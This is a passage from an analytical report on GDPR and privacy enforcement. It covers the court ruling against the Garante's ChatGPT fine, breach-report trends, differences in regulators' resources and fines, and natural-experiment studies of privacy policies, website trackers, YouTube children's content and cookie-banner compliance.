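When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless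 the first has already made its final decision. It concluded that the Garante should have sent the file to the Irish authority. The court did not examine the other nine grounds, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The web page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now shows a notice that the authority has temporarily removed the decision. In March 2026 the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. The decision was the only final one in Europe about the launch period of generative AI, so the European count for that period fell from one to zero, for a reason unrelated to how ChatGPT handles personal data. The count also never included the most important event, the ban that changed the product, because the ban was not a fine.

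The size of the fine is no better a guide to seriousness. The Cross-Border Data Forum article compares OpenAI's €15 million fine with the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company widely criticised for mass surveillance, and questions whether the two cases deserved such similar sums. Its author still thought the Garante's findings against OpenAI were hard to dispute.

### Why more breach reports can be good or bad news

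The GDPR requires organisations to report personal data breaches to their data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. DLA Piper counted an average of 443 reports a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from 363. The average had been flat for several years and had never passed 400 before.

The survey explains the rise in two ways. One passage attributes it to a widely reported increase in malicious cyberattacks. Another says the cause is unclear and that media attention and new EU laws with their own reporting duties may be making organisations more attentive to breaches. The second is more careful, because the number of reports depends on both how many breaches happen and what share of them organisations notice and report. If 1,000 breaches happen each day and organisations report 36.3% of them, the authorities receive 363 reports. Reports would rise to 443 if either breaches rose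 to about 1,220 or the reporting rate rose to 44.3%, with the other unchanged. More breaches would mean that security got worse or attackers got better, while a higher reporting rate would mean that compliance improved.

Fear of penalties complicates this further, because a frightened company may report things that the law doesn't require it to report, as many did in the GDPR's first two years. The explanations do predict different things elsewhere:

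| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| More breaches | Records that don't depend on the legal duty, such as insurance claims, rise by a similar proportion |
| Better reporting | Of the breaches known from other sources, a larger share reaches the authority. If the new laws are the cause, the rise concentrates in the sectors they cover |
| Fear of penalties | Reports jump after a publicised fine in the same country or industry, and more of them concern trivial incidents |

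Auditing a random sample of organisations for breaches, whether or not they had reported any, would separate the first two directly. Comparing trends across countries is riskier, because DLA Piper had to extrapolate where countries supplied data for only part of the year, and some countries changed how they record reports.

The definition of a reportable breach can also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and giving them 96 hours to do so. If that becomes law, the daily count of reported breaches will probably fall sharply, even if attackers steal as much data as before.

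## Regulators' capacity and differences between countries

According to the European Data Protection Board's annual report for 2025, the Irish data protection authority imposed four fines that year, totalling €531 million. The Slovak authority imposed 542, totalling €469,000, or about €865 each. Ireland could look like Europe's toughest enforcer if judged by the total value of fines, and Slovakia if judged by their number.

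### Six countries, several rankings

In the table below, the totals since 2018 come from DLA Piper and the 2025 fines from the European Data Protection Board's annual report. The Board (2023) gathered the figures on staff and draft decisions for the European Commission's review of the GDPR. The figures per person use rounded current populations. The Board's recent figures omit the UK because it has left the EU.

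| | Ireland | Luxembourg | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fined, May 2018 to January 2026 | €4,039m | €747m | €1,127m | €137m | €135m | €90m |
| Total fined per person | €750 | €1,100 | €16 | €1.60 | €2.80 | €1.30 |
| Number of fines in 2025 | 4 | 7 | 84 | 499 | 324 | – |
| Fines in 2025 per million people | 0.7 | 10 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | – |
| Staff in 2023 (full-time equivalent) | 220 | under 100 | 288 | 1,100 | 245 | – |
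| Draft cross-border decisions as lead authority, 2018–2023 | 382 | 73 | 90 | 154 | 93 | 33 |

Ireland has fined the most in total, but in 2025 it imposed the fewest fines per person of the five EU countries. Luxembourg has the highest total per person only because of its fine against Amazon, which a court has since annulled. Without that fine, Luxembourg's total since 2018 is about €560,000, or 82 cents per person, the lowest of the six countries.

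Single cases also distort the larger countries' figures. German authorities issued €48 million in fines in 2025, but €45 million of that came from two fines on one telecoms provider, so the other 497 fines averaged about €6,000. France's total of €487 million for the year probably includes the €325 million fine on Google over cookies, which falls under the ePrivacy rules.

Some differences come from national law. Denmark's authority can't fine anyone and only recommends a sum to the courts. In 2025 a Danish court raised a furniture company's fine from about €13,300 to about €200,700 because it counted the whole corporate group's turnover. The Board's table still gives €13,300 as Denmark's total for the year. The Czech authority can't fine public bodies, which are often fined in Ireland. Slovenia imposed no GDPR fines before 2023 because its parliament hadn't passed the necessary law.

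Even the number of fines differs between sources. *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026), by the Spanish information security association ISMS Forum, counts 526 fining decisions in Europe in 2025 and ranks Spain first. The Board's table adds up to 2,161 fines and ranks Slovakia first. The total value of the fines differs by only about 1% between the two sources, so the fines missing from ISMS Forum's count are probably very small.

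Staff numbers also need adjusting, but population is a poor way to do it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had about 41 staff per million residents in 2023, roughly ten times as many as France's regulator, but it also supervises several of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its 295 staff at the end of 2025 amount to about 0.7 per million people in the EU. The right figure lies somewhere between the two, because many of those staff handle ordinary Irish complaints.

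### The lead-authority system in operation

Ireland is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, and Luxembourg for Amazon, because the companies have their European headquarters in those countries. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, points out in its *2023 DPA report* (2023) that other authorities can't intervene in such a case until the lead authority produces a draft decision.

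The other authorities can then object, as they did in the WhatsApp case, and the Board settles any remaining dispute. An authority can avoid the wait by taking urgent measures in its own country for up to three months and then asking the Board to make them final. After such a request in 2023, the Board ordered final measures against Meta's use of personal data for behavioural advertising.

From May 2018 to November 2023, regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg wrote almost a third of the 1,436 draft decisions in cross-border cases, although the two countries have only about 1.3% of the EU's population. German regulators wrote 154, but Ireland and Luxembourg handle most of the cases against very large companies, and those cases produce the largest fines.

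ICCL reported that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's "EU-level decisions". That percentage must describe a small number of disputes rather than Ireland's 382 drafts, because by late 2023 the Board had issued only about a dozen binding decisions for all countries together. The disputes were important, though, and included the WhatsApp fine. According to noyb, its two biggest cases against Meta also had to go through the Board before Ireland imposed fines totalling almost €1.6 billion, and without them there would not be much left of Ireland's record. On DLA Piper's newer total, about €2.4 billion would be left.

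The Irish authority challenged three of the Board's 2022 decisions in court, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

Since then the open disputes have stopped. *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that 2025 was the second year in a row without a binding decision. Authorities completed 572 cross-border decisions in 2025, compared with 990 in the first five and a half years of the GDPR. The Board attributes the lack of disputes to growing consensus. That is plausible, and lead authorities may have learned from the earlier disputes what size of fine their counterparts would accept. Ireland fined TikTok in 2025 without the Board having to settle a dispute. The count of cross-border cases is weaker evidence, since the Board warns that one entry in its register can cover several complaints, depending on how each authority organises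 its work.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It also requires authorities to exchange views earlier, so that disagreements emerge before the draft is finished, and sets common rules on complaints and the right to be heard. When the Commission proposed the regulation in 2023, the Board welcomed the aim of reaching consensus earlier.

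The WhatsApp inquiry took just over 24 months to reach a draft, so it would have missed the normal deadline and met the extended one. Google's location inquiry, which took more than six years to end in a fine, would almost certainly have missed both. But the regulation doesn't provide any staff. Authorities could meet the deadlines by working faster, opening fewer inquiries or settling more of them, so the number of decisions after 2027 may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to companies' conduct.

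### What 18 authorities planned and what they did

A regulator may issue few fines by choice or because it lacks resources. A conference paper, *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing how authorities said they intended to enforce the law with their record.

The study scored each authority from 0 to 4 on two scales, after 16 interviews with current and former staff of authorities and other experts. The monitoring scale gave a point each for accepting complaints from anyone, having to handle every complaint, starting investigations without a complaint, and widening an investigation beyond the original complaint. The coercion scale gave a point each for fining without a second chance, fining without a formal warning, having had no lenient phase when the GDPR began, and naming the companies under investigation. France scored 4 for monitoring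 and 2 for coercion, while Latvia scored 3.5 and 0.

The paper gives the share of authorities with a high-deterrence strategy as "almost half" in some passages and 55% in others. The figures differ because ten of the 18 authorities score at or above the midpoint on both scales, but Austria and Iceland only just reach it for monitoring, and excluding them leaves eight.

However, in data on 15 of the authorities for 2019 and 2020, nine investigated about a third of complaints or fewer, and 11 used fines in less than half of their enforcement actions. The Dutch authority, which scored 3 for monitoring, investigated 0.2% of the complaints it received.

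To explain these patterns, the study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that nearly always occur together with a given outcome. It doesn't estimate how much an extra expert or euro adds on average. The conditions for each authority were press coverage of data protection, the number of technical experts, whether the authority said it had enough resources, and whether its budget depended on the fines it collected. An authority could partly meet a condition, so six technical experts counted as the midpoint between few and many.

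France, Poland and the UK had experts and enough resources, and chose a strategy of wide monitoring. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia chose the same strategy without experts or enough resources. All of these five except Slovakia then failed to act as planned, which the study associates with their lack of means. Bulgaria described a soft strategy but investigated 74% of complaints and used fines in 77% of its enforcement actions. Its budget depends partly on fines. No combination of conditions explained how coercive an authority intended to be, and press coverage did not help explain any of the results.

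The study is exploratory. Of the 31 national authorities approached, 17 replied, as did Hamburg's. The sample leaves out Spain, as well as Ireland and Luxembourg, whose authorities take the lead on the largest technology companies. The study also relies on officials' assessments of their own resources and strategies. Handling every complaint is a doubtful measure of strategy because it is often a legal duty.

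The study adds up the differences between plan and action regardless of their direction, so the Czech result combines two opposite gaps. The Czech authority investigated far less than its monitoring score suggested, but it used fines in 83% of its enforcement actions despite scoring 0 for coercion. A lack of staff might explain the first gap, but it can hardly explain why the authority fined more than it intended.

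### Does more money mean more fines?

Authorities often blame low enforcement on a lack of money. The GDPR requires each country to give its authority the staff, money and premises it needs to work effectively (EU Fundamental Rights Agency, 2024). In the Board's 2023 figures, the vast majority of authorities said they did not have enough resources, and 57% said they weren't properly equipped for cross-border cooperation. Authorities have an incentive to report shortages because they ask their governments for funding, but their reports may still be accurate.

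The 18-authority study measured the enforcement records of 15 authorities. The eight that said they had enough resources used fines in an average of 21% of their enforcement actions, compared with 48% for the seven that said they did not. Some of these authorities took only a handful of actions, so the gap may be partly noise, but it does not support the argument that regulators fine more often when they have more resources.

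Budgets don't predict the number of fines. Between 2020 and 2024 the budget of Slovakia's authority grew by 6% and that of the Dutch authority by 62%, but in 2025 Slovakia imposed 542 fines and the Netherlands four. Spain's authority received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and imposed about €48 million in fines with the same staff and budget as in previous years, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more*.

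noyb uses the Netherlands as its main evidence that authorities lack will more than money. In 2023 the Dutch authority had a budget of almost €37 million and imposed fines of only €1.98 million. But the result depends heavily on the year:

| Year | Dutch fines |
|---|---|
| 2023 | €1.98 million in total |
| 2024 | €290 million in a single fine on Uber |
| 2025 | €1.2 million in total |
| 2026 | €825 million in a single fine on Uber |

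The extra money appears to have achieved nothing on the 2023 and 2025 figures, but looks like one of the best investments in European regulation on the 2024 and 2026 figures. Large investigations take years, so an authority that hires investigators in 2021 may not issue any resulting fines until 2024 or later. Comparing budgets and fines in the same year misses this delay. noyb's comparison also implies that an authority should earn back its budget, which is not its job.

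Capacity probably matters more for speed. Romania's authority, which had one of the heaviest workloads per employee in the 18-authority study, took an average of 18 months to close a complaint. Sweden's, with roughly five times as many staff per complaint, took about two and a half months. Disputes also take up staff time, with each ordinary binding decision occupying an average of 3.5 of the Board's own staff for three months.

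Budget cuts also have effects that fine statistics show late or never. Austria's data protection authority has announced that it will restrict its activities because of cuts, according to noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*. The investigations it doesn't open won't appear in any count. The Irish Times reported that Ireland's authority asked for an extra €10 million and got about €3 million for 2026, and nobody will be able to say which inquiries the rest would have paid for.

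Money and staff limit what an authority can do, but within that limit its priorities, national law and a few large cases determine how much it fines. Testing whether a better-funded authority changes what companies do requires comparing companies rather than regulators.

### Advice instead of fines

Some regulators choose to fine rarely. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is the best-known example, and DLA Piper describes its approach as "less is best". John Edwards, who became Information Commissioner in 2022, argued that year that a fine on a public body comes out of the budget for its services, so the people whose data leaked suffer twice. In 2024 he argued that the number and size of fines are a poor guide to a regulator's impact, and that large fines on technology companies would tie his office up in litigation for years.

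Ireland's long list of unpaid fines supports the argument about litigation. The argument about public bodies is also strong, because fining them mostly moves money from one part of the state to another.

Advice can also reach far more organisations than formal cases. In 2025, 32 European authorities asked organisations how they handle people's requests to delete their data. The authorities received 764 replies, and the Board then published non-binding recommendations. The Irish authority issued ten final decisions that year.

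Critics say the UK regulator is neglecting enforcement. In November 2025 more than 70 civil liberties groups, academics and privacy advocates wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee to ask for an inquiry into what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity". The regulator still issues fines for poor security. In 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita the equivalent of €16 million over a breach in which hackers stole millions of people's data. Outside security, its approach can be hard to distinguish from leniency. When Meta began offering British users a choice between accepting targeted advertising and paying a subscription, the regulator welcomed the move, noting that the starting price was close to half that in the EU. The Board has set a very high bar for such schemes in the EU.

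The case for advice is weaker for companies than for public bodies, because advice seems to work best when backed by a threat, as the warning letters to Norwegian polluters were. Its effect may also not spread to other companies. In Telle's experiment, the importers that the authority audited improved, but a warning letter had no effect. If that holds for data protection, a regulator that relies on advice has to contact each company, and would need more staff than one whose fines deter companies it never contacts.

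## Natural experiments on stricter and weaker enforcement

Companies under strict and lax authorities differ in more than enforcement. The strict country may have customers who care more about privacy, or richer companies with better lawyers. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a law, a deadline or a budget changes for some companies but not others, and compare how much each group's behaviour changes.

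### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose that websites under a strict authority load an average of 14 trackers (pieces of code through which outside companies follow visitors) before a new law and 11 after it. Under a lax authority the average falls from 14 to 13. A before-and-after comparison would credit the strict authority with the whole fall of 3. But sites also lost one tracker where hardly anyone enforced the law, perhaps because browsers began to block some of them, and the strict group would probably have lost that one anyway. Subtracting it gives:

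(11 − 14) − (13 − 14) = −2

Strictness then accounts for a fall of 2 trackers per site. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The groups don't need to start at the same level, so if the lax group had gone from 20 to 19, the estimated effect would still be a fall of 2.

The lax group stands in for what the strict group would have done under a lax authority. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can't prove that, but they can look for evidence against it. They usually plot both groups over several earlier periods. If both had stayed around 14 trackers for years, the assumption is reasonable. If the strict group had already been losing one tracker per period while the lax group stayed level, half of the apparent effect would just be the old trend continuing. Researchers can also rerun the calculation as if the law had arrived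 a year early, which should give an effect of zero, or check whether the result holds with a different comparison group.

These checks miss some problems. Another event may affect only one group just as the law takes effect, such as a national newspaper association telling its members to drop a tracking company. The comparison group may also react to the law. If websites in the country with lax enforcement copy those in the stricter country, the method underestimates the effect of strict enforcement.

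### Easy and hard duties in German privacy policies

All 16 German states apply the same GDPR, but each funds its own data protection authority, which supervises the firms headquartered in that state. That makes Germany a good place to test whether regulators' funding changes what firms do. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, collected 585,329 versions of privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and mid-2021.

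The GDPR requires a privacy policy to disclose a list of facts, such as the legal basis for using the data, and to do so in clear and plain language. An inspector can check the disclosures against the list, but whether the language is plain is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers modelled how a firm would treat these two duties. The numbers below are invented but follow the model's rules. A policy is worth 100 to the firm if the regulator doesn't challenge it and nothing if it does. The regulator checks both duties, and an inspection detects missing disclosures 90% of the time and poor readability 60% of the time.

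| What the firm complies with | Expected gain if each duty costs 40 | Expected gain if each duty costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both duties | 20 | 40 |
| Disclosure only | 24 | 28 |
| Readability only | 6 | 7 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

When compliance is expensive, the firm discloses everything and risks being caught breaking the readability duty. When compliance is cheaper, it meets both duties. But if the regulator can afford to check only one duty and always checks disclosure because it is easier, the firm ignores readability even at a compliance cost of 30, since it earns 70 that way and 40 by complying with both. Extra money for the regulator should therefore mostly affect readability, because firms already comply with the disclosure duty. The model also implies that an underfunded regulator should inspect readability more often than disclosure, although a real one would be tempted to do the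 opposite.

The researchers measured disclosure by using software to sort each policy's paragraphs by topic, then counting the topics and the words in the relevant paragraphs. After the GDPR took effect, the number of topics rose by about 50% and the number of words in the relevant paragraphs by almost 80%. These percentages are changes in logarithms multiplied by 100, and an exact conversion gives increases of about 63% and 118%.

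They measured readability with two standard scores based mainly on sentence and word length. One got worse by 4% and the other improved by 0.4%. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, repeated the test with 33 scores, and about two thirds got worse.

Every German firm came under the GDPR on the same day, so there is no comparison group for the law itself. The timing is still persuasive evidence of an effect, because firms barely changed their privacy policies when legislators passed the GDPR in 2016, but disclosure jumped in the quarter when authorities could begin to fine them.

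The budget comparison is closer to a true difference-in-differences because it tests whether policies changed more in states with better-funded authorities. Disclosure did not change more in those states, which matches the model's prediction. The researchers report that more money helped readability, but the effect appears in only one of the two scores and only at the 10% level, a weak standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten. The effect is also small. Budgets in 2018 ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm, and on the published estimates that whole gap would shrink a 4% decline in readability by less than one percentage point. In the same estimates, policies became slightly harder to read as their authority's budget rose before 2018, and the GDPR weakened that link without reversing it.

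In the newer paper's ranking of the states, the two extremes don't fit the budget explanation. Readability fell almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the northeast, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the southwest, although northeastern authorities are generally better funded.

The researchers also compared industries, using the British regulator's past cases to guess which ones German firms would expect their own regulators to watch. Readability fell by 3.2% in the most heavily policed industries and by 4.5% in industries with no cases. But it fell at least as much in industries with low and medium enforcement as in those with none, so the decline did not shrink steadily as enforcement rose.

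Firms whose policies had been hardest to read made them about 2% easier to read, while the policies that had been easiest became about 10% harder. The researchers take this as a sign that the law worked on the firms that most needed to improve. But many firms may also have copied similar standard texts in 2018, which would have moved policies towards average readability whatever the regulator did.

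### Websites under strict and lax authorities

A firm can rewrite its privacy policy without changing how it handles data. A website's use of outside technology companies is closer to actual practice, and anyone can observe it, because a visitor's browser contacts the advertising, analytics, hosting and social media companies that supply parts of the page. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded these contacts on the home pages of 27,303 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018. They browsed through a French connection so that sites would treat them as visitors from the EU.

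Just before the GDPR took effect on 25 May, the average site used 14.5 of these vendors. A week later it used 12.4, or 15% fewer, and three quarters of that drop happened within days of the deadline. Advertising vendors fell by 24%.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid control group. Sites outside Europe also had to obey the GDPR if they targeted Europeans, and some may have applied their GDPR changes to all their visitors. They therefore rely on a before-and-after comparison, as in the German study of disclosure. This comparison is convincing over one week, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have made thousands of sites drop vendors in the same few days.

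They also tested whether stricter authorities produced a larger fall, which is the question in the invented example. They measured strictness using a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 people responsible for company data whether their national authority was stricter than others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece laxest. They then gave each website a strictness score based on where its visitors lived.

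The differences were modest. Once the researchers accounted for each site's popularity, advertising and visitors' incomes, the direct effect of strictness was too small to distinguish from zero. This null result is weak because the measure of strictness came from a ten-year-old survey of impressions, and a better measure might have found an effect. The result still counts against the idea that companies responded in May 2018 mainly to the reputation of their own regulator.

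The size of the maximum penalty may have mattered more. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the maximum GDPR fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a site with few European visitors risks as large a fine as any other site of its size while earning very little revenue from Europe. The deterrence model would predict this pattern, although sites with few European visitors may differ in other ways.

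Even the vendor count is an imperfect measure of what happens to people's data, because a site can cut several vendors and still send its visitors' data to the largest one. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's in 98.9% of cases.

### One settlement and 5,066 YouTube channels

In September 2019 YouTube settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, paid $170 million, and YouTube agreed to stop collecting personal data from viewers of children's videos. On 1 January 2020 it switched off personalised advertising on those videos worldwide, along with features such as playlists and notifications.

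In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how the settlement affected video creators. They followed 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of these channels published only children's videos, 3,772 published none, and the rest published a mixture. The channels that published none served as the comparison group.

Relative to that group, children's channels released 18% fewer videos after the change, and mixed channels 16% fewer. Among children's channels, 17.5% released nothing in 2020, compared with about 5% of the others. The children's channels that kept releasing videos also spent less on each one. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that the share of their material that was original fell by 9%, and the share of their videos with hand-made captions fell by 28%. Views fell by 20%.

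This is the best-designed of the three privacy studies because it has a real comparison group, and the two kinds of channel had similar trends before the settlement. The main worry is that advertisers moved money from children's videos to other channels, which would have raised the comparison group's output and exaggerated the gap. The researchers saw no jump in that group's output in 2020, so this effect was probably small. Their list of channels dates from June 2021, so it omits channels that had collapsed by then, and the true fall may be larger than the study estimated.

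The figure for views is less reliable than the figure for videos. The data on views begin only in October 2019, after YouTube had announced the settlement, and the pandemic closed schools soon after the change took effect. If lockdowns changed children's viewing differently from adults', the method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the settlement.

The settlement bound one company, YouTube, which then changed its software for everyone. Most of what creators did afterwards was a reaction to lost income. One creator showed the researchers that its advertising prices had fallen by 73%. Side effects this large are evidence that YouTube changed its practice. An earlier study by Lefrere and colleagues found that the GDPR had no effect on how much content websites published. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this may be because European sites had changed so little.

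### Lotteries and press releases in workplace safety

Unlike these three studies, research on workplace safety isolates the effect of a fine or an inspection on the company that received it. It has the advantage that the regulator sometimes chose at random whom to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers detected no harm to jobs, sales or credit ratings.

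The workplace inspection study measures injuries, the harm that the rules exist to prevent, while the German study measures texts. Its result is consistent with Telle's Norwegian lottery, in which audits reduced later violations. Both inspection studies measure only specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the firm inspected. If the possibility of an inspection makes every workplace safer, uninspected firms also improve, and comparing them with inspected firms leaves out that gain.

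General deterrence, the effect on other firms, needs a different design. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to issue press releases about workplaces that it fined at least $40,000, and sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Comparing other firms near workplaces just above and just below the cutoff is therefore almost as good as assigning the press releases at random. The comparison would fail if inspectors adjusted fines to get publicity or to spare a firm from it.

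Matthew Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* and found that publicity about one workplace led others to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. JLC, a trade magazine for builders, put the improvement in compliance at 73%.

The figure of 210 is a comparison between two ways of spending an additional dollar. It doesn't mean that a regulator can replace inspectors with press officers, because each press release reported a fine that followed an inspection.

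It is also unclear how far the result applies to technology companies. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers, who had read about the neighbouring firm. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may already be reducing the effect. App users are more scattered than factory workers and rarely bargain with the company as a group. But the details of the publicity also seem to matter a great deal. Unlike Telle's warning letter, which had no effect, OSHA's press releases named a firm in the same line of business, gave the size of its fine, and reached workers as well as managers. A data protection authority that keeps its fines confidential, as some in Europe do, loses this deterrent.

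### Why some changes last and others fade

Websites used fewer vendors after the GDPR, but the drop didn't last. By early December 2018 the average site was back to about 14.6 vendors, slightly more than before the law, though the number of advertising vendors was still 6% below its starting level.

About a fifth of the rebound may reflect growth that would have happened without the GDPR. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law, and if that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors in December. On that assumption, the law was still reducing the number by about 0.4 vendors per site, compared with 2.1 in the first week. Sites that installed consent pop-ups also added vendors, but that explains under 2% of the rebound. Only a third of the links that sites had broken in May came back, and most of the increase came from new links between sites and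 existing vendors.

The researchers also suggest that websites became less afraid of punishment. European authorities criticised the industry repeatedly but didn't issue large fines over cookies until December 2020. Vendor use was lower when and where people searched Google more often for the GDPR, and those searches peaked around the deadline and fell quickly over the summer. If public attention made sites expect enforcement, they would have expected it less as attention faded. Nobody measured what the sites expected, so this is a plausible guess.

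A second deadline provides a partial test. The French authority published detailed rules on cookie consent in October 2020 and announced that it would enforce them from April 2021. Between those dates, it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Around the April deadline, the average number of vendors in the researchers' scans fell from 12.3 to 11.8 within four weeks. The drop is small, but the sample covers leading sites from every EU country, most of which had less to fear from the French authority than French sites did. The data end in June 2021, too early to tell whether the number rose again. A larger fall of about 7% between August and October 2020 coincided with a new technical standard from the advertising industry's trade body, so regulators' deadlines weren't the only influence on vendor numbers.

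After YouTube switched off personalised advertising on children's videos, output of these videos stayed below its earlier level through the end of 2020, because creators could not switch the advertising back on. Creators still controlled the label that marks a video as made for children, and compliance with the labelling rule was less reliable. Disney later paid $10 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had mislabelled children's videos on YouTube, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

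German firms also kept their longer privacy policies. The number of topics stayed at its new level until the data end in 2021, and the amount of detail kept growing, even though few of these firms can ever have been inspected. A policy costs money once, when a lawyer drafts it, and shortening it would save nothing. A website that gives up tracking loses money every day, because advertising prices fall by about half without cookie identifiers. A deadline can therefore be enough to produce a one-off change, but a company that keeps losing money by complying has a reason to slip back as soon as it thinks nobody is checking.

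Whether a regulator can check compliance depends on the wording of the rule as well as on what outsiders can observe. Software can count a site's vendors, but the GDPR doesn't set a maximum, so no number is a violation in itself. Software can also score the readability of any privacy policy, but the GDPR doesn't set a minimum score. The French rule was easier to enforce because a site that loads advertising cookies before the visitor agrees has plainly broken it.

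Some American states set a minimum readability score for insurance contracts. Texas requires at least 40 on a common scale, and Gambato and colleagues calculated that fewer than 30% of German privacy policies would meet an equivalent standard. A minimum score for privacy policies would let a small authority check thousands of them automatically, but it would also tempt firms to write for the formula, which gives higher scores to short words and sentences even if readers don't learn what happens to their data.

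## Audits of products and surveys of compliance staff

Johnson and colleagues counted the vendors on thousands of websites without help from a regulator or a company. Outsiders can use the same approach to check whether companies comply with a rule. Most such audits have looked at cookie banners. The fullest audit of an AI rule looked at New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

### How outsiders check

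To audit cookies, researchers write a program that opens a website in an ordinary browser and records every request the page makes and every cookie it stores. The program then finds the consent banner, clicks a button and records what changes. A site that stores advertising cookies before the click, or after a click on "reject", has very probably broken the ePrivacy rules. Researchers test apps in a similar way, by installing them on a phone they control, routing the traffic through their own computer and noting which companies receive data, as far as encryption allows.

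Only a person can test compliance with some duties. For example, a tester can ask a company for a copy of their own data and see whether it arrives on time, or search its website for a notice that the law requires.

These methods are better at finding violations than at proving compliance, because outsiders can't follow data once it reaches a company's servers. Test visits can also differ from real ones, because many test browsers start with no history. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) examines what happens when people accept cookies on one site and then visit another that uses the same tracking company. Their browser already holds that company's cookie and can send it from the second site, even though that site offers a way to refuse.

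### Cookie banners since 2020

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading suppliers of consent banners. Only 11.8% of them met a minimum standard drawn from the law, under which visitors must actively agree, refusing must be as easy as accepting, and no boxes may be ticked in advance. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so sites have a lot to gain from leaving it out.

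A banner that looks lawful can also record consent the visitor never gave. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, checked what 1,426 European sites stored after a visit. They found 141 sites that recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 that recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Of the 560 sites they tested thoroughly, 54% had at least one suspected violation.

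In 2025 Nouwens and a different team audited popular sites across Europe and found that 15% of banners met a minimum standard. They saw little evidence that regulators' guidance or fines had affected compliance. Their audit covered many more countries and suppliers than the one that found 11.8%, so the small difference between the two figures is weak evidence of progress.

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying old copies of the same pages from two internet archives. They checked a sample of 11,364 sites in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%.

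The rise is large, but more than two thirds of these sites still had no clear way to refuse six years after the GDPR took effect. The archives are also missing parts of some pages. When the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, they found that their program had caught only 53% of the banners. The trend is therefore more reliable than the share measured in any one year, as long as the program missed compliant and non-compliant banners at similar rates.

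The test was also lenient, because it counted a reject option on any layer of the banner. In December 2021 the French authority fined Google and Meta a total of €210 million for not putting "reject" on the same layer as "accept", but a site with that design could pass the test.

### Before and after the French fines

Dimova and colleagues used the archives to track French sites around the time of those fines. In March 2022, 16% more French sites complied, and another 22% did by September. Google had announced in April that it would redesign its banner, which may explain why some sites waited. French sites had not reacted this way when the authority published its recommendation on cookies, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. Fines for one specific omission seem to have prompted changes that the detailed recommendation and its deadline had not.

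This result rests on 81 French sites that had a banner throughout, so each site counts for more than one percentage point. Reject buttons also spread faster across the whole sample in 2022, and French sites followed the general trend. The French fines may have had little to do with this, or they may equally have worked everywhere, since Google changed its banner across the EU. A difference-in-differences comparison can't separate these explanations if the fines also affected the comparison group. One of the researchers also works at the French authority, which has an interest in the answer.

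Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers counted cookie cases and fines in a public database that noyb runs. A selection of countries shows how loosely the counts fit the conduct:

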